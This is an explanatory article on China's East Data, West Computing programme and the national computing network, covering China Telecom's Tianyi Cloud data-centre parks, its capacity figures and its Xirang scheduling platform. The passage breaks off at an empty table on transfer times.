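# China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud in East Data, West Computing and the national computing network

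## What East Data, West Computing is and which documents set it up

East Data, West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese state programme that concentrates new data centres in eight regions and moves suitable computing work from the east of China to the west. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, launched it with three other central bodies in February 2022. The planners want it to grow into a national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网), which would connect data centres belonging to many owners and send a user's job to available machines anywhere in the country.

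The programme addresses a mismatch between where computing is needed and where it is cheap to provide. Most demand comes from the eastern cities, where land and electricity are expensive. The west has cheap land, cooler air and plentiful wind and solar power, but few customers. Operators left to choose for themselves build near customers because shorter distances allow faster responses. Guizhou, a province in the south-west, was an early exception, and Apple moved most of its Chinese users' data there in 2018. According to the newsletter sinocities, in *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?*, the national programme scaled up Guizhou's experiment, at a cost that the NDRC put at 400 to 500 billion yuan. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts it as China's fourth great transfer scheme, after those that carry water north and electricity and gas east. Unlike the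 electricity scheme, it keeps the power in the west and sends the computing work there.

China Telecom, one of the country's three state-owned carriers, takes part through its data centres, its backbone network and its cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, which rents out computing. The carrier set up a cloud branch in 2012, and the present subsidiary dates from 1 July 2021, according to the World Internet Conference's *Growth Potential award-winning enterprise*, a profile published with an award. On 12 July 2022 the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises the big central state firms, announced that China Telecom was bringing in several of those firms as strategic investors to build a "national cloud" (国云). On 24 July a SASAC deputy head, Weng Jieming, spoke of a national public cloud platform under Chinese technical control. *共铸国云 智领未来丨天翼展翅,铸强国之云* (2023),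 a trade-press article that Tianyi Cloud republished, reports both events and says that China Telecom took the lead in building the national cloud on the basis of Tianyi Cloud. In 2024 sinocities still put the combined share of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei at around 75% of China's cloud market.

### Terms and units

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network lines they need. Some servers do general computing on ordinary processors. Others use accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Chinese officials call this second kind of computing intelligent computing (智算).

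The planners measure computing capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second, or 1,000 PFLOPS, a smaller unit that local governments often use. According to the glossary in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), one EFLOPS is roughly the capacity of five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or two million ordinary laptops.

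These figures can be compared only at the same numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. A chip works faster but less exactly at FP16 (16 bits) than at FP32, and AI tolerates the lower accuracy, so operators quote AI capacity at FP16. FP64, used in scientific work, is slower still. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in June 2026, a figure that Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) gives at FP16. The government's target for all computing at the end of 2025 was 300 EFLOPS, which Hanso gives at FP32, so the sevenfold gap between the two numbers doesn't show how far China beat its target. The June 2026 figure can be compared with the 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing that Huanqiu's *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速* reported for June 2025, and the increase is consistent with the official growth rate of 177%.

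Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. For every unit of electricity the computing equipment uses, cooling and power conversion use half a unit at a PUE of 1.5 and a fifth of a unit at 1.2. China's average PUE was 1.5 in 2021, according to Hanso, and 1.42 in mid-2025, according to Huanqiu.

Latency is the delay before data arrives, and the Chinese targets mostly measure it in one direction, in milliseconds (ms). Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so data needs at least 11 ms to travel the 2,200 km from China Telecom's Guizhou campus to Beijing, even on a perfectly straight cable. Tianyi Cloud gives the actual time as under 20 ms. That delay is unnoticeable in an email backup but far too long for high-frequency trading.

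### Eight hub nodes and ten clusters

The eight regions, called hub nodes, come from a plan the NDRC published in May 2021, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (the hub implementation plan). The state wants data centres in the hubs built in ten clusters. The plan allowed up to two clusters in each hub that spans several jurisdictions and one in each single-province hub.

| Hub node | Data-centre clusters | Location |
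| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | About 150 km north-west of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta; Wuhu | Just west of Shanghai; Anhui province |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Southern outskirts of Chengdu; Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Outside Guiyang, the provincial capital |
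| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Near Hohhot, the regional capital |
| Gansu | Qingyang | About 190 km north-west of Xi'an |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Desert country in Ningxia |

The first four hubs in the table have many users nearby, which is why the NDRC grouped Chengdu and Chongqing with the eastern hubs even though they are in the west. The clusters in these four hubs are to serve work that needs fast replies. China Daily (2022) gave the industrial internet and telemedicine as examples, and added that operators would gradually move data centres out of the big cities even in these hubs. The other four hubs, in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, received the work that can wait: background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup for the whole country.

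In the Chinese text of the hub implementation plan, the latency limits differ between clusters and cities. Data centres in a cluster should generally reply within 20 ms one way, and the work listed for clusters includes video calls, securities trading and AI inference (running a finished model for its users). The 10 ms limit applies to smaller data centres inside city limits, which handle work such as high-frequency trading and connected cars. The NDRC therefore did not rule out interactive work in the west on grounds of latency, though it told the western clusters to take offline work first. The limits are easy to misread, and sinocities takes them to be 10 ms for the eastern hubs and 20 ms for the remote ones.

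### The documents from 2020 to 2026

At the end of December 2020, the NDRC, the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT and the National Energy Administration issued the first of the founding documents, guiding opinions on a "national integrated big data center" system. China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* traces the programme to this text. *Norms to spur big data collaborations* (Ouyang, 2020) reported that the government presented it as part of its push for "new infrastructure" and economic recovery. In China, guiding opinions state a direction and leave the detail to later documents.

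The hub implementation plan, which the NDRC adopted on 24 May 2021 and published two days later, set out the details, according to a briefing for the Japanese bank Mizuho (Liu, 2021). It names the hubs and includes measures to influence where data centres are built. Large data centres should in principle go where renewable energy is plentiful. Chinese authorities ration energy use, and the ministries promised to help qualifying projects inside the clusters obtain a quota. They would also put new internet exchange points near the hubs. To avoid "blind" investment and empty buildings, they wanted each cluster to set entry standards that included rack utilisation (上架率), the share of installed racks that hold working equipment. Much less of the text concerns sharing. Government bodies and firms were to pool their own computing resources, and the ministries would "support" scheduling across clouds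 and data centres.

A three-year action plan with targets for 2023 followed in July 2021. Hanso lists the targets as 200 EFLOPS of national capacity, 60% rack utilisation, a PUE below 1.3 and latency under 20 ms.

The programme launched on 17 February 2022 with a notice to start construction at the eight hubs and ten clusters. That year's requirements included a PUE below 1.25 for eastern data centres and below 1.2 for western ones. The government gave no completion date. Provincial officials then set up working groups, and the money came largely from companies. In May 2024, sinocities added up public reports of completed and planned projects and arrived at a total of about 240 billion yuan, with China Mobile and China Telecom the largest operators. The head of the National Data Administration, a body founded in 2023 to coordinate data policy, said that direct investment in the hubs had reached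 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024 and had set in motion a total of more than 200 billion.

In October 2023 MIIT and five other bodies issued their action plan for computing infrastructure. It set national capacity targets of 220, 260 and 300 EFLOPS for 2023, 2024 and 2025, with the share of intelligent computing rising from 25% to 35%. By 2025, 80% of fibre connections between clusters were to have a latency within 1.5 times the theoretical minimum, which is the time light would need to cover the distance by road or cable route. MIIT also wanted latency of at most 5 ms between important facilities within a hub, and closer scrutiny of new projects wherever rack utilisation was below 50%. The ministries asked for intelligent computing centres in the western hubs, which in 2021 had been a place for backups. Training a large AI model suits a cheap, distant site because it takes enormous amounts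 of electricity and doesn't need a reply within 20 ms. The ministries were still asking everyone to "explore" scheduling, which means deciding which site and machines run a job, and when.

The national network got its own founding document in December 2023, when the NDRC, the National Data Administration and three other bodies issued implementation opinions on deepening East Data, West Computing and building the integrated network. China Daily's *国家算力网 national computing power network* (2023) reproduces the goals for the end of 2025:

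- The hubs take more than 60% of all new computing capacity in the country, and use theirs at a rate "significantly" above the national average.
- Demonstration areas have networks with latency of 1 ms within a city, 5 ms within a region and 20 ms between hubs.
- New data centres in the hubs get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources.
- Users find computing much easier to use and clearly cheaper, and the fees for sending data between hubs fall by a large margin.

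The goals for building and networking are numerical, but those for use and price are worded loosely, which makes it hard to show that the state missed them. Progress on the numerical goals looks good. Huanqiu reported in August 2025 that latency was within 20 ms between hubs and within 5 ms between clusters and the main cities around them. By March 2026 the hubs held more than 80% of China's intelligent computing, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). That figure covers total capacity, while the 60% target covers new capacity, so it doesn't prove that the hubs met the target, but they probably did.

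The milestones for 2026, 2028 and 2029 that commentators attach to the programme come from a wider document, the NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), written with the National Data Administration and MIIT. The guidelines schedule pilot tests and common technical standards until 2026, large-scale interconnection that reaches large and medium-sized cities by 2028, and the main structure in place by 2029. Most of the text concerns catalogues, digital identities and data trading, with computing as one layer underneath, so Hanso overstates the overlap in calling this data infrastructure almost synonymous with East Data, West Computing. The computing layer does include an important requirement for a national platform to monitor and dispatch computing power.

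MIIT's 2025 computing interconnection action plan (*算力互联互通行动计划*) sets a separate timetable for connecting computing resources that belong to different owners. It covers "public" computing power, roughly what owners offer to outside customers, and calls for connecting these resources first and forming a network afterwards. By 2026 the ministry wants common standards and identifiers, and links between the public resources of the country's leading computing firms. By 2028 standardised connections should reach most public computing power nationwide.

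Both ideas then entered planning at the highest level. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for advancing East Data, West Computing and building what People's Daily terms "a national integrated computing power network". In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, decided to strengthen the planning and building of "six networks". Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) lists the computing network with water, new power grids, new telecommunications, underground urban pipelines and logistics. Computing had until then counted as a facility that supports one industry. The decision ranks it with the water supply, as Xinhua's *十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) explained in July. Officials now describe the layout as "8+10+3": the eight hubs, the ten clusters and three zones where planners develop computing and electricity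 together.

National policy since April has mostly set direction without numbers. The State Council, China's cabinet, discussed computing infrastructure in September and asked for better monitoring and scheduling and more backbone fibre. In October the party's cyberspace commission issued a national informatisation plan, and Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026) quotes its instruction to speed up the network and coordinate it with electricity. A digital-economy action plan from the National Data Administration repeats the call, according to Yicai's *国家数据局组织实施数字经济发展“十五五”行动计划* (2026), published on 24 November. In both summaries the network is one item on a long list, with no target and no named operator. The provinces are more specific. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), dated 15 June, aims for 100 EFLOPS of intelligent computing that the city can schedule by 2027, some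 of it from machines in Xinjiang, and more than 10,000 companies using computing power.

### Building capacity and sharing it

East Data, West Computing sets where computing capacity is built, and the national computing network is the means of sharing it. Official texts increasingly mention the two in the same sentence, but they are separate projects with different requirements. Energy quotas and cheap land can get capacity built in the chosen places, while sharing it requires fast and affordable lines, software that runs on other people's machines, and rules about who pays whom.

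As a way of siting computing capacity, the programme has succeeded in Qingyang, Gansu. The city had no large server halls when the state chose it in 2021. Its capacity reached 50 EFLOPS by the end of 2024, according to Hanso's table, and more than 110 by the end of 2025. People's Daily expected it to pass 200 by the end of 2026, with 22 more buildings planned that year.

By the spring of 2025, the first policy had worked in Qingyang, but the second, sharing, had not. In Hanso's account, data leaving Qingyang for the east first went west to Lanzhou and then back through Xi'an. Renting a private line of one gigabit a second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which could make up 75% of the price of a job and wipe out the saving on electricity. Some eastern jobs could not run in the west at all. Hanso, who relies here on a Beijing industry association, suggests that operating systems differed between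 data centres, or that jobs written for GPUs were sent to sites that had only ordinary processors. More than half the racks in Qingyang stood empty, according to the same association. A year later, People's Daily described China Mobile's halls in Qingyang as running at full capacity, so these findings should not be assumed to hold today.

The national computing network was partly in place in 2026. By June, a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, could monitor about 72% of China's intelligent computing, according to People's Daily. By September, a separate China computing power platform had more than 10,000 registered companies and 2,000 products on its marketplace, and National Business Daily's *全国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (2026) reported the official view that a unified national pattern had "basically formed". These figures don't count jobs that moved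 between machines with different owners. In January, *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), from MIIT's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), said that computing power across regions and owners was still hard to find, move and use well, and that the carriers and local governments were each connecting only their own part. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that two basic questions remained open: whether the network needs a single scheduling authority, and how the owners should divide the benefits.

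## China Telecom's data centres at the hubs

China Telecom's two big western parks, in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, are older than the state programme they now serve. The telecoms news site C114, in *中国电信云计算“南核”不牛?习大大都来* (2015), described them as the company's northern and southern "cores", the most important of its 378 data centres. The state included both regions among its hub nodes in 2021.

### The layout codes

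China Telecom describes the spread of its sites in number codes. Tianyi Cloud adopted "2+4+31+X" in 2020, a year before the state named the hubs, and explained the parts in *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022):

| Part of the code | Places | Intended work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The parks in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou | Storage, backup and offline analysis for the whole country |
| 4 | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Yangtze River Delta, Greater Bay Area, Chengdu-Chongqing | Video, online shopping and other work with many users nearby |
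| 31+X | All 31 provincial-level regions, including Gansu and Ningxia, and further important cities | Connected cars, drones and other work that needs the fastest replies |

Tianyi Cloud wrote that this layout closely matched the state's. The two layouts matched for six of the eight hubs, including in how they divided the work. The exceptions are Gansu and Ningxia, which China Telecom had put in the same tier as every other province instead of giving them national computing work that can tolerate delay.

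By 2025 the code had become "4+4+31+X", which the World Internet Conference gives without explanation. Gansu and Ningxia probably joined Inner Mongolia and Guizhou in the first group, which would make the first eight places the eight hubs. Inner Mongolia and Guizhou still have a special role in storage, for which China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* lists them as the two national centres.

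The codes give the number of places but not how much equipment each one holds. Under a 2022 plan, China Telecom expected to have 85% of its data-centre capacity at the eight hubs by the end of 2025, and to shift the balance between east and west from 7:3 to 6:4, which would still have left most of the capacity in the east.

### The Inner Mongolia park

The northern park lies 25 km south of Hohhot, in what is now the Horinger cluster. China Telecom launched the project in 2011, began construction in 2012 and opened the park in 2013. The 100-hectare site had a planned investment of 17.35 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *China Telecom Cloud Computing Inner Mongolia Information Park* (2018). The commercial directory Baxtel gives the full design as 42 data-centre buildings with more than 100,000 racks and over a million servers.

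It is harder to say how much of this the company has built. China Daily put the park's server capacity at 700,000 in 2018 and expected three million by 2020. That forecast is about three times what the finished park was meant to hold, so I wouldn't

 rely on either number. The park did keep growing after the programme began. In June 2022 builders started on another 45,000 square metres, as China Daily's *Major cloud computing project breaks ground in Horinger* (2022) reported.

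Cheap electricity and cold weather drew the company there. Power cost 0.26 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2016, according to China Daily (2016). The temperature stays below 10°C for more than 200 days a year, and the park uses the cold outside air for cooling, according to *共铸国云 智领未来丨绿色低碳,“东数西算”实践者* (Zhang Jiali, 2023), a telecoms newspaper article. Baxtel lists a PUE of 1.26, which is above the state's 2022 limit of 1.2 for the west, but the figure is undated and may be older than the limit.

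The park began as a storage and hosting site. By July 2024, Tianyi Cloud (2024) described its Inner Mongolia site as a large, low-cost public centre for intelligent computing. Two years later the park offered 16 EFLOPS, including 15.6 of intelligent computing, according to Inner Mongolia News's *算力规模全国第一后* (2026). The same article gives a total of 143 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for the 62 computing centres in the Horinger New Area, so China Telecom has about a ninth.

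Trunk lines of 400 gigabits a second connect the park with Beijing, Xi'an and Taiyuan. Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026) puts the delay from Hohhot at 5 ms to the Beijing region and 20 ms to the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area. Hohhot is therefore close enough to Beijing for work that the 2021 hub plan left to data centres inside the city. Its delay to Shanghai and Guangzhou only just meets the 20 ms limit for clusters.

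China Telecom plans to invest more than 10 billion yuan in computing in Inner Mongolia between 2026 and 2030. It wants to run the Horinger park and a second one in Ulanqab, a city between Hohhot and Beijing, as a single base with at least a gigawatt of power.

### The Guizhou park

China Telecom began building the southern park in 2013, before any other operator had started in Gui'an. As of August 2015, four of the 29 planned data buildings were finished, according to C114. The plan also included 50,000 racks, 800,000 servers and an investment of 7 billion yuan. Ten years later the park had 15 buildings, about half the number planned, according to Pan (2025), in *贵安三个数据中心入选“2025年度国家绿色数据中心”名单*. Two more were under construction, and staff expected another 5,000 racks in 2026.

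The published PUE figures for this park show how much depends on what the operator chooses to quote:

- In 2015, with only the first buildings running, C114 reported a PUE below 1.3.
- For 2020, Tianyi Cloud gave a best value of 1.18.
- In January 2023, Zhang Jiali wrote that energy-saving work had brought the annual average below 1.35.
- In November 2025, Pan reported a fall from 1.35 to below 1.2.

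The annual average determines the electricity bill, whereas a best value may reflect only a cold week or one efficient building. If Pan's figure is an average, the park now meets the western limit, though it probably didn't when the programme started. Part of the saving comes from filtered outside air, which the mild climate makes possible. According to C114, China Telecom didn't use this system in Inner Mongolia because the air there was too dirty.

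Guizhou also moved quickly from storage to accelerators. In July 2022 Tianyi Cloud had 1.5 million processor cores and nearly 1,600 petabytes of storage in the province, and it was planning a national backup centre there. Direct lines ran from the park to 23 major cities, as the company reported in *让数据奔驰在“云”间 天翼云助力贵州筑牢算力底座* (2022). The park's intelligent computing has since grown from nothing to 10 EFLOPS, according to Pan. China Telecom was the first to arrive, but other owners have grown faster and it now owns a small part of the cluster. Guiyang and Gui'an together had more than 100 EFLOPS by June 2025, and *Gui'an New Area builds China's premier data and computing hub* (2026), on a provincial government site, gives 170 EFLOPS for Gui'an alone a year later.

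### Accelerator clusters in the east

The company's best-known AI machines are near Beijing and Shanghai. According to the World Internet Conference, Tianyi Cloud built China's first two liquid-cooled centres that each hold 10,000 Chinese-designed accelerators in a single cluster. The accelerators in a cluster sit close together on very fast links, so thousands can train one model. Liquid cooling lets the operator pack them more tightly than air cooling would.

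China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports four clusters of 10,000 accelerators. The Beijing and Shanghai centres are presumably two of them. A third may be the site in southern China that the company and Alibaba opened in April 2026 with 10,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips (Joshi, 2026, *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*).

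China Telecom is still building heavily in the east. On 8 December 2025 it started the second phase of its park in Lin-gang, a development zone in Shanghai. According to *China Telecom launches Phase II of its Lin-gang data center* (2025), a notice from the zone's administration, the project will cost 25 billion yuan and have a capacity of 290 MW, and the site will house core parts of Tianyi Cloud. Lin-gang, on the coast south-east of the city, belongs to the Yangtze River Delta hub but is outside the hub's cluster, which lies to the west. The project costs more than twice the minimum that the company has promised to invest in Inner Mongolia over five years.

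In the Greater Bay Area, China Telecom is building inside the designated cluster, at Shaoguan. Work on the second phase of its data centre there began in February 2026, with 68 MW for computing equipment and a planned PUE below 1.2, according to Seetao's *China Telecom's Guangdong Hong Kong Macao Greater Bay Area data center* (2026).

### Green power in Ningxia and Qinghai

In Ningxia, one of the western hubs, China Telecom has built what it calls the country's first large project to supply data centres directly with green power. With direct supply, a wind or solar plant feeds the data centre over a dedicated line instead of through the public grid. In its interim results, the company says the project raised the green share of electricity at its new hub data centres above the state's 80% target.

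That share excludes older buildings and everything outside the hubs. The company's total green electricity was 4.2 billion kWh in 2025 and just over 1.7 billion in the first half of 2026, a slower pace than in 2025.

China Telecom also has a data centre in Qinghai, a province next to Gansu that is not one of the national hubs. The centre opened in the city of Haidong on 14 July 2022. It runs entirely on traceable clean electricity, needs no air conditioning on 314 days a year and has a PUE below 1.2. Zhang Jiali opens with it as an example of East Data, West Computing in practice. *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例*, an official collection of good practice, lists it among the national green data centres for 2023.

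But Qinghai is not a hub node. In 2021 the ministries promised help with energy quotas for projects inside the clusters, and China Telecom's own target of 85% at the hubs puts Haidong in the other 15%. Zhang Jiali does not mention any eastern customer whose work the centre has taken over. The centre is in the west and follows the programme's ideas about energy, but it falls outside the programme as the state defined it. China Telecom's building in Lanzhou, on the same official list, is in a hub province, Gansu, but outside the province's cluster, which is in Qingyang.

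### How much the company owns

China Telecom owned 46 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025. It added 24.8 in the first half of 2026 and reached 70.8, an increase of 54%. The company also publishes a total of 118.8 EFLOPS, which includes other owners' machines that its platform can reach.

That is about 3% of the country's intelligent computing, which totals 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16, if China Telecom's figure is also at FP16. The company doesn't state the precision, but it is very likely FP16. Xinhua reports that a China Mobile centre in Hohhot gets 6.7 EFLOPS from about 20,000 accelerators, or roughly 335 trillion operations a second per chip. Huawei's Ascend 910B performs at about that rate at FP16, so China Mobile appears to count at FP16, and China Telecom has little reason to use a measure that gives a lower total.

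The national total is uncertain. An Ulanqab official told Inner Mongolia News that the city's 165 EFLOPS made up 8.7% of China's computing power, which implies a national total of only about 1,900 EFLOPS. On that basis, China Telecom's share would be closer to 4%.

Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, based on satellite images, the size of the cooling equipment and what it knows about chip supply, give a better sense of scale. It gives the results in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at a campus in Ulanqab that ByteDance may be using. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 at Huawei's campus near Hohhot.

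If China Telecom's figure is for FP16 and its chips run twice as fast at 8 bits, as is usual, all the accelerators it owns equal about 72,000 H100s. Either of those two campuses would then have more AI computing power than all of China Telecom.

The company's power figures are harder to interpret because they probably measure different things. At the end of 2025 it reported a "rack power capacity" of more than 3.2 GW, and in August 2026 a "total power capacity" of nearly 8 GW, with 16 campuses of around 100 MW. If the two terms meant the same thing, China Telecom would have added over 4 GW in half a year. Even at a fifth of Lin-gang's price of about 86 million yuan per megawatt, that would have cost some 70 billion yuan, more than twice the entire company's capital spending of 32.4 billion in those six months.

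The second figure therefore probably covers more. Rack power normally means the power that the computing equipment can draw. Adding cooling and conversion losses at a PUE of 1.25 would bring 3.2 GW to only 4 GW, so these alone can't explain the gap. The rest may be electricity that the company has secured for unfinished buildings, since its annual results mention building up reserves of server rooms and power at the hubs. Or the total may count backup supply lines.

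Accelerators use a small part of this power. At the efficiency that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's campus, 72,000 H100-equivalents would need about 150 MW, less than 5% of the 3.2 GW. Most of the rest presumably goes to ordinary servers and customers who rent space for their own machines.

### What the machines have trained

The best evidence that the large clusters work is TeleChat, a family of language models from TeleAI, China Telecom's AI institute. TeleAI trained the first version on 640 Nvidia A100 chips. For the next generation, it moved to Tianyi Cloud's computing centre in Shanghai and used up to 8,000 Huawei Ascend processors, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The largest of these models has 115 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The company trained these models in one of the most expensive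 cities in China, although training suits the distant west.

Wang and colleagues also give an idea of how much computing a rated EFLOPS delivers in practice. The model's own arithmetic used 34% to 36% of the chips' theoretical speed, which is respectable for a run of this size. Hardware failures were the main cause of interruptions. More than a third of these failures were in the optical modules, which send data over fibre, and the memory attached to the accelerators. The core hardware averaged four days between failures, and the longest unbroken stretch of training lasted twelve days.

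The next series, TeleChat3-MoE, is about ten times larger. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, only a few of many specialised sub-networks process each piece of text, so the model can grow without a matching rise in computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* that the largest version has 1.1 trillion parameters and that the team trained it on 8,192 Ascend devices. They do not name the training site.

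Before one large MoE training run on thousands of devices, the team found that the same job gave different results on two hardware platforms. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, diverged even when both platforms used the same model, settings, starting weights and data. The engineers compared the calculation stage by stage. The first loss value matched, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, was correct. The difference appeared in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The engineers found that the software frameworks applied weight decay differently. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly to keep them from growing too large. Once the engineers fixed this, the loss curves matched and full-scale training could begin.

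The chips also needed adjusting. Ascend processors switch to a power-saving mode when their tasks are very short, and MoE training involves many short tasks, so the processors kept slowing down during training. A firmware change raised training speed by 25 to 30% on 4,096 devices. Liu and colleagues wrote their report with Huawei, whose engineers could change the firmware. An ordinary customer moving a training job from Nvidia chips to a distant Ascend cluster would need similar help.

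## How computing power is shared between distant sites

China Telecom shares computing power through Xirang (息壤), a software platform named after a soil in Chinese legend that grows by itself. Xirang finds available machines across sites and owners and assigns jobs to them. By December 2024, Tianyi Cloud had expanded the platform to also help customers train and run AI models. The national network depends mainly on the original scheduler.

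### One job from request to bill

Suppose a company in Beijing has 100 terabytes of video and wants to train a model on it in Guizhou. *东数西算算网协同调度业务场景白皮书* (Purple Mountain Laboratories, 2025) describes the steps in such a job. The laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing, draw on their work with a 400-gigabit network that joins the eight hubs. The paper doesn't describe Xirang, but Xirang's published functions fit the same steps.

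Owners first register their processors, accelerators, memory and storage, then report how much is idle, either regularly or in real time. Xirang connects to other owners' machines through plug-ins and a gateway and measures their computing power in common terms, according to Tianyi Cloud. Xirang 2.0, the 2026 version, supports more than 20 kinds of chip.

The company that needs computing power names its dataset, which has a unique identifier, and specifies the computing, storage and bandwidth it wants and the price it will pay. Tianyi Cloud intends Xirang's scheduler for customers who need a particular region, chip or price and want to find a matching supplier anywhere in the country.

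**Choosing a site.** In 2024, Xirang could already choose sites based on computing efficiency, carbon efficiency, delay and security, according to Tianyi Cloud. Version 2.0 has 16 algorithms that schedule computing, network lines and AI models together. China Telecom doesn't explain in its interim results how the algorithms weigh a cheaper site against a slower connection. Training can tolerate delays, so a cheap site in Guizhou is a reasonable choice for the Beijing company.

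In the laboratories' design, one module sets up a network path and another copies the data. The system releases the path for the next job as soon as the copy is complete. If the dataset keeps growing, processing starts immediately and the system keeps the two copies synchronised.

The machines in Guizhou train the model and return the result. The system then deletes the temporary files, but the company can leave its video in Guizhou for the next job. Tianyi Cloud says that on clusters of 10,000 Chinese accelerators, its software cut the time needed to resume training after a fault from hours to minutes.

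Providers usually bill by the card-hour (one accelerator for one hour), by the amount of bandwidth and, for finished AI models, by the token, a small piece of text. A card-hour buys different amounts of work on different chips, so DataCanvas (九章云极), a computing firm, sells a unit of 312 trillion operations a second for one hour, at 18 yuan, as its chairman Fang Lei told China Securities Journal in June 2026. This unit still measures rated speed, and programs reach different fractions of that speed on different chips.

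An owner with its own scheduler can also send a job to the shared platform when its machines are full. The platform then excludes that owner's machines from its search, because otherwise the two systems could keep sending the job back and forth.

### The national platform of 2023

On 5 June 2023, China Telecom and CAICT launched what they called the country's first national platform for scheduling computing power. Liao (2023) reported in *CAICT, China Telecom Unveil Country's First National Computing Power Scheduling Platform* that it connected Tianyi Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Global Times' *China's national integrated algorithm scheduling platform released* (2023) called it version 1.0.

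No later version of the 2023 system seems to have appeared under that name. CAICT's own January 2026 report on the country's progress in connecting computing power does not mention it. The report describes a newer national service platform, which had connected 136 providers with 117 EFLOPS by December 2025. CAICT may have absorbed the 2023 system into the newer platform or dropped it, but there is no public evidence either way.

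China Telecom launched a national platform in 2023, but in the new design it is one of several participants in a national platform run by others. That platform assigns identifiers to computing resources and monitors them, while the carriers' own platforms, such as Xirang, connect to it as "industry nodes".

Two other systems are easy to confuse with the 2023 platform. One is a Beijing test platform, which Tianyi Cloud says runs on Xirang and presented its second-phase results in the same month. The other is C2NET, a government-backed network. Feng reported in *China's national computing power network accepts first provinces* that it had just over 3 EFLOPS when it admitted its first provinces.

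### What "accessed" capacity means

At the end of June 2026, China Telecom had 118.8 EFLOPS of "self-owned and accessed" intelligent computing, of which it owned 70.8 and others owned about 48. Six months earlier the total was 91 EFLOPS, of which others owned 45. Nearly all the growth therefore came from China Telecom buying machines, while the capacity it accessed from others grew by only about 3 EFLOPS.

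China Telecom doesn't define "accessed" where it gives the figure. The word could mean at least three things to a customer:

- A listing: the platform knows that the machines exist, and the customer can ask for them.
- A reservation: the owner has set machines aside for the platform's customers.
- Guaranteed use: the customer has a contract for a certain amount of computing at a certain time.

The safest assumption is that the platform lists connected machines and can use them only if they are idle. CAICT describes several levels of control that a platform can have over connected machines, and it counts identifiers for all computing resources separately from those for available ones. Schedulers can reserve machines, but China Telecom has not published how much of the 48 EFLOPS it can reserve.

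Some of the accessed computing power may not be for sale. Xirang also runs private pools, including one for central state firms and one for a university that wanted to combine its departments' machines. If China Telecom counts these pools as accessed, the total may include computing power that outside customers have no right to use.

CAICT reports that by about the end of 2025, the three carriers' test networks for connecting computing power had served more than 7 million users and delivered more than 16 million card-hours. A single cluster of 10,000 accelerators could deliver that much in about 67 days. The test networks may not include much of the carriers' ordinary business, but the figure suggests that sharing was still limited.

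### The delay between hubs

China Telecom says it had reduced the delay between the eight hubs to less than 12 ms by the end of 2025. It doesn't specify whether the figure is one-way or round-trip, or whether it is an average or a maximum.

Light takes 11 ms to travel one way from Guizhou to Beijing, which leaves 1 ms for detours and for the equipment that forwards the signal. The claim is therefore just about possible for a one-way trip on this route. It can't be a maximum for round trips, since a round trip between Guizhou and Beijing would take at least 22 ms.

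Other reports make China Telecom's figure doubtful even as a one-way maximum. In 2026 Huanqiu gave 20 ms as the limit between hubs nationally and 12.4 ms for the fastest hub, Chengdu-Chongqing. Xinhua put Hohhot at 20 ms from the Greater Bay Area. China Telecom's network may be faster than the others, but its figure is more likely an average or applies only to its best routes.

An extra 8 ms at the start hardly matters to the Beijing company, because it is moving a large file and needs bandwidth.

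### Moving 100 terabytes

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so 100 terabytes are 800 trillion. On a line that runs at full speed the whole time, the transfer takes:

| Line speed | Time for 100 terabytes |
| --- | --- |
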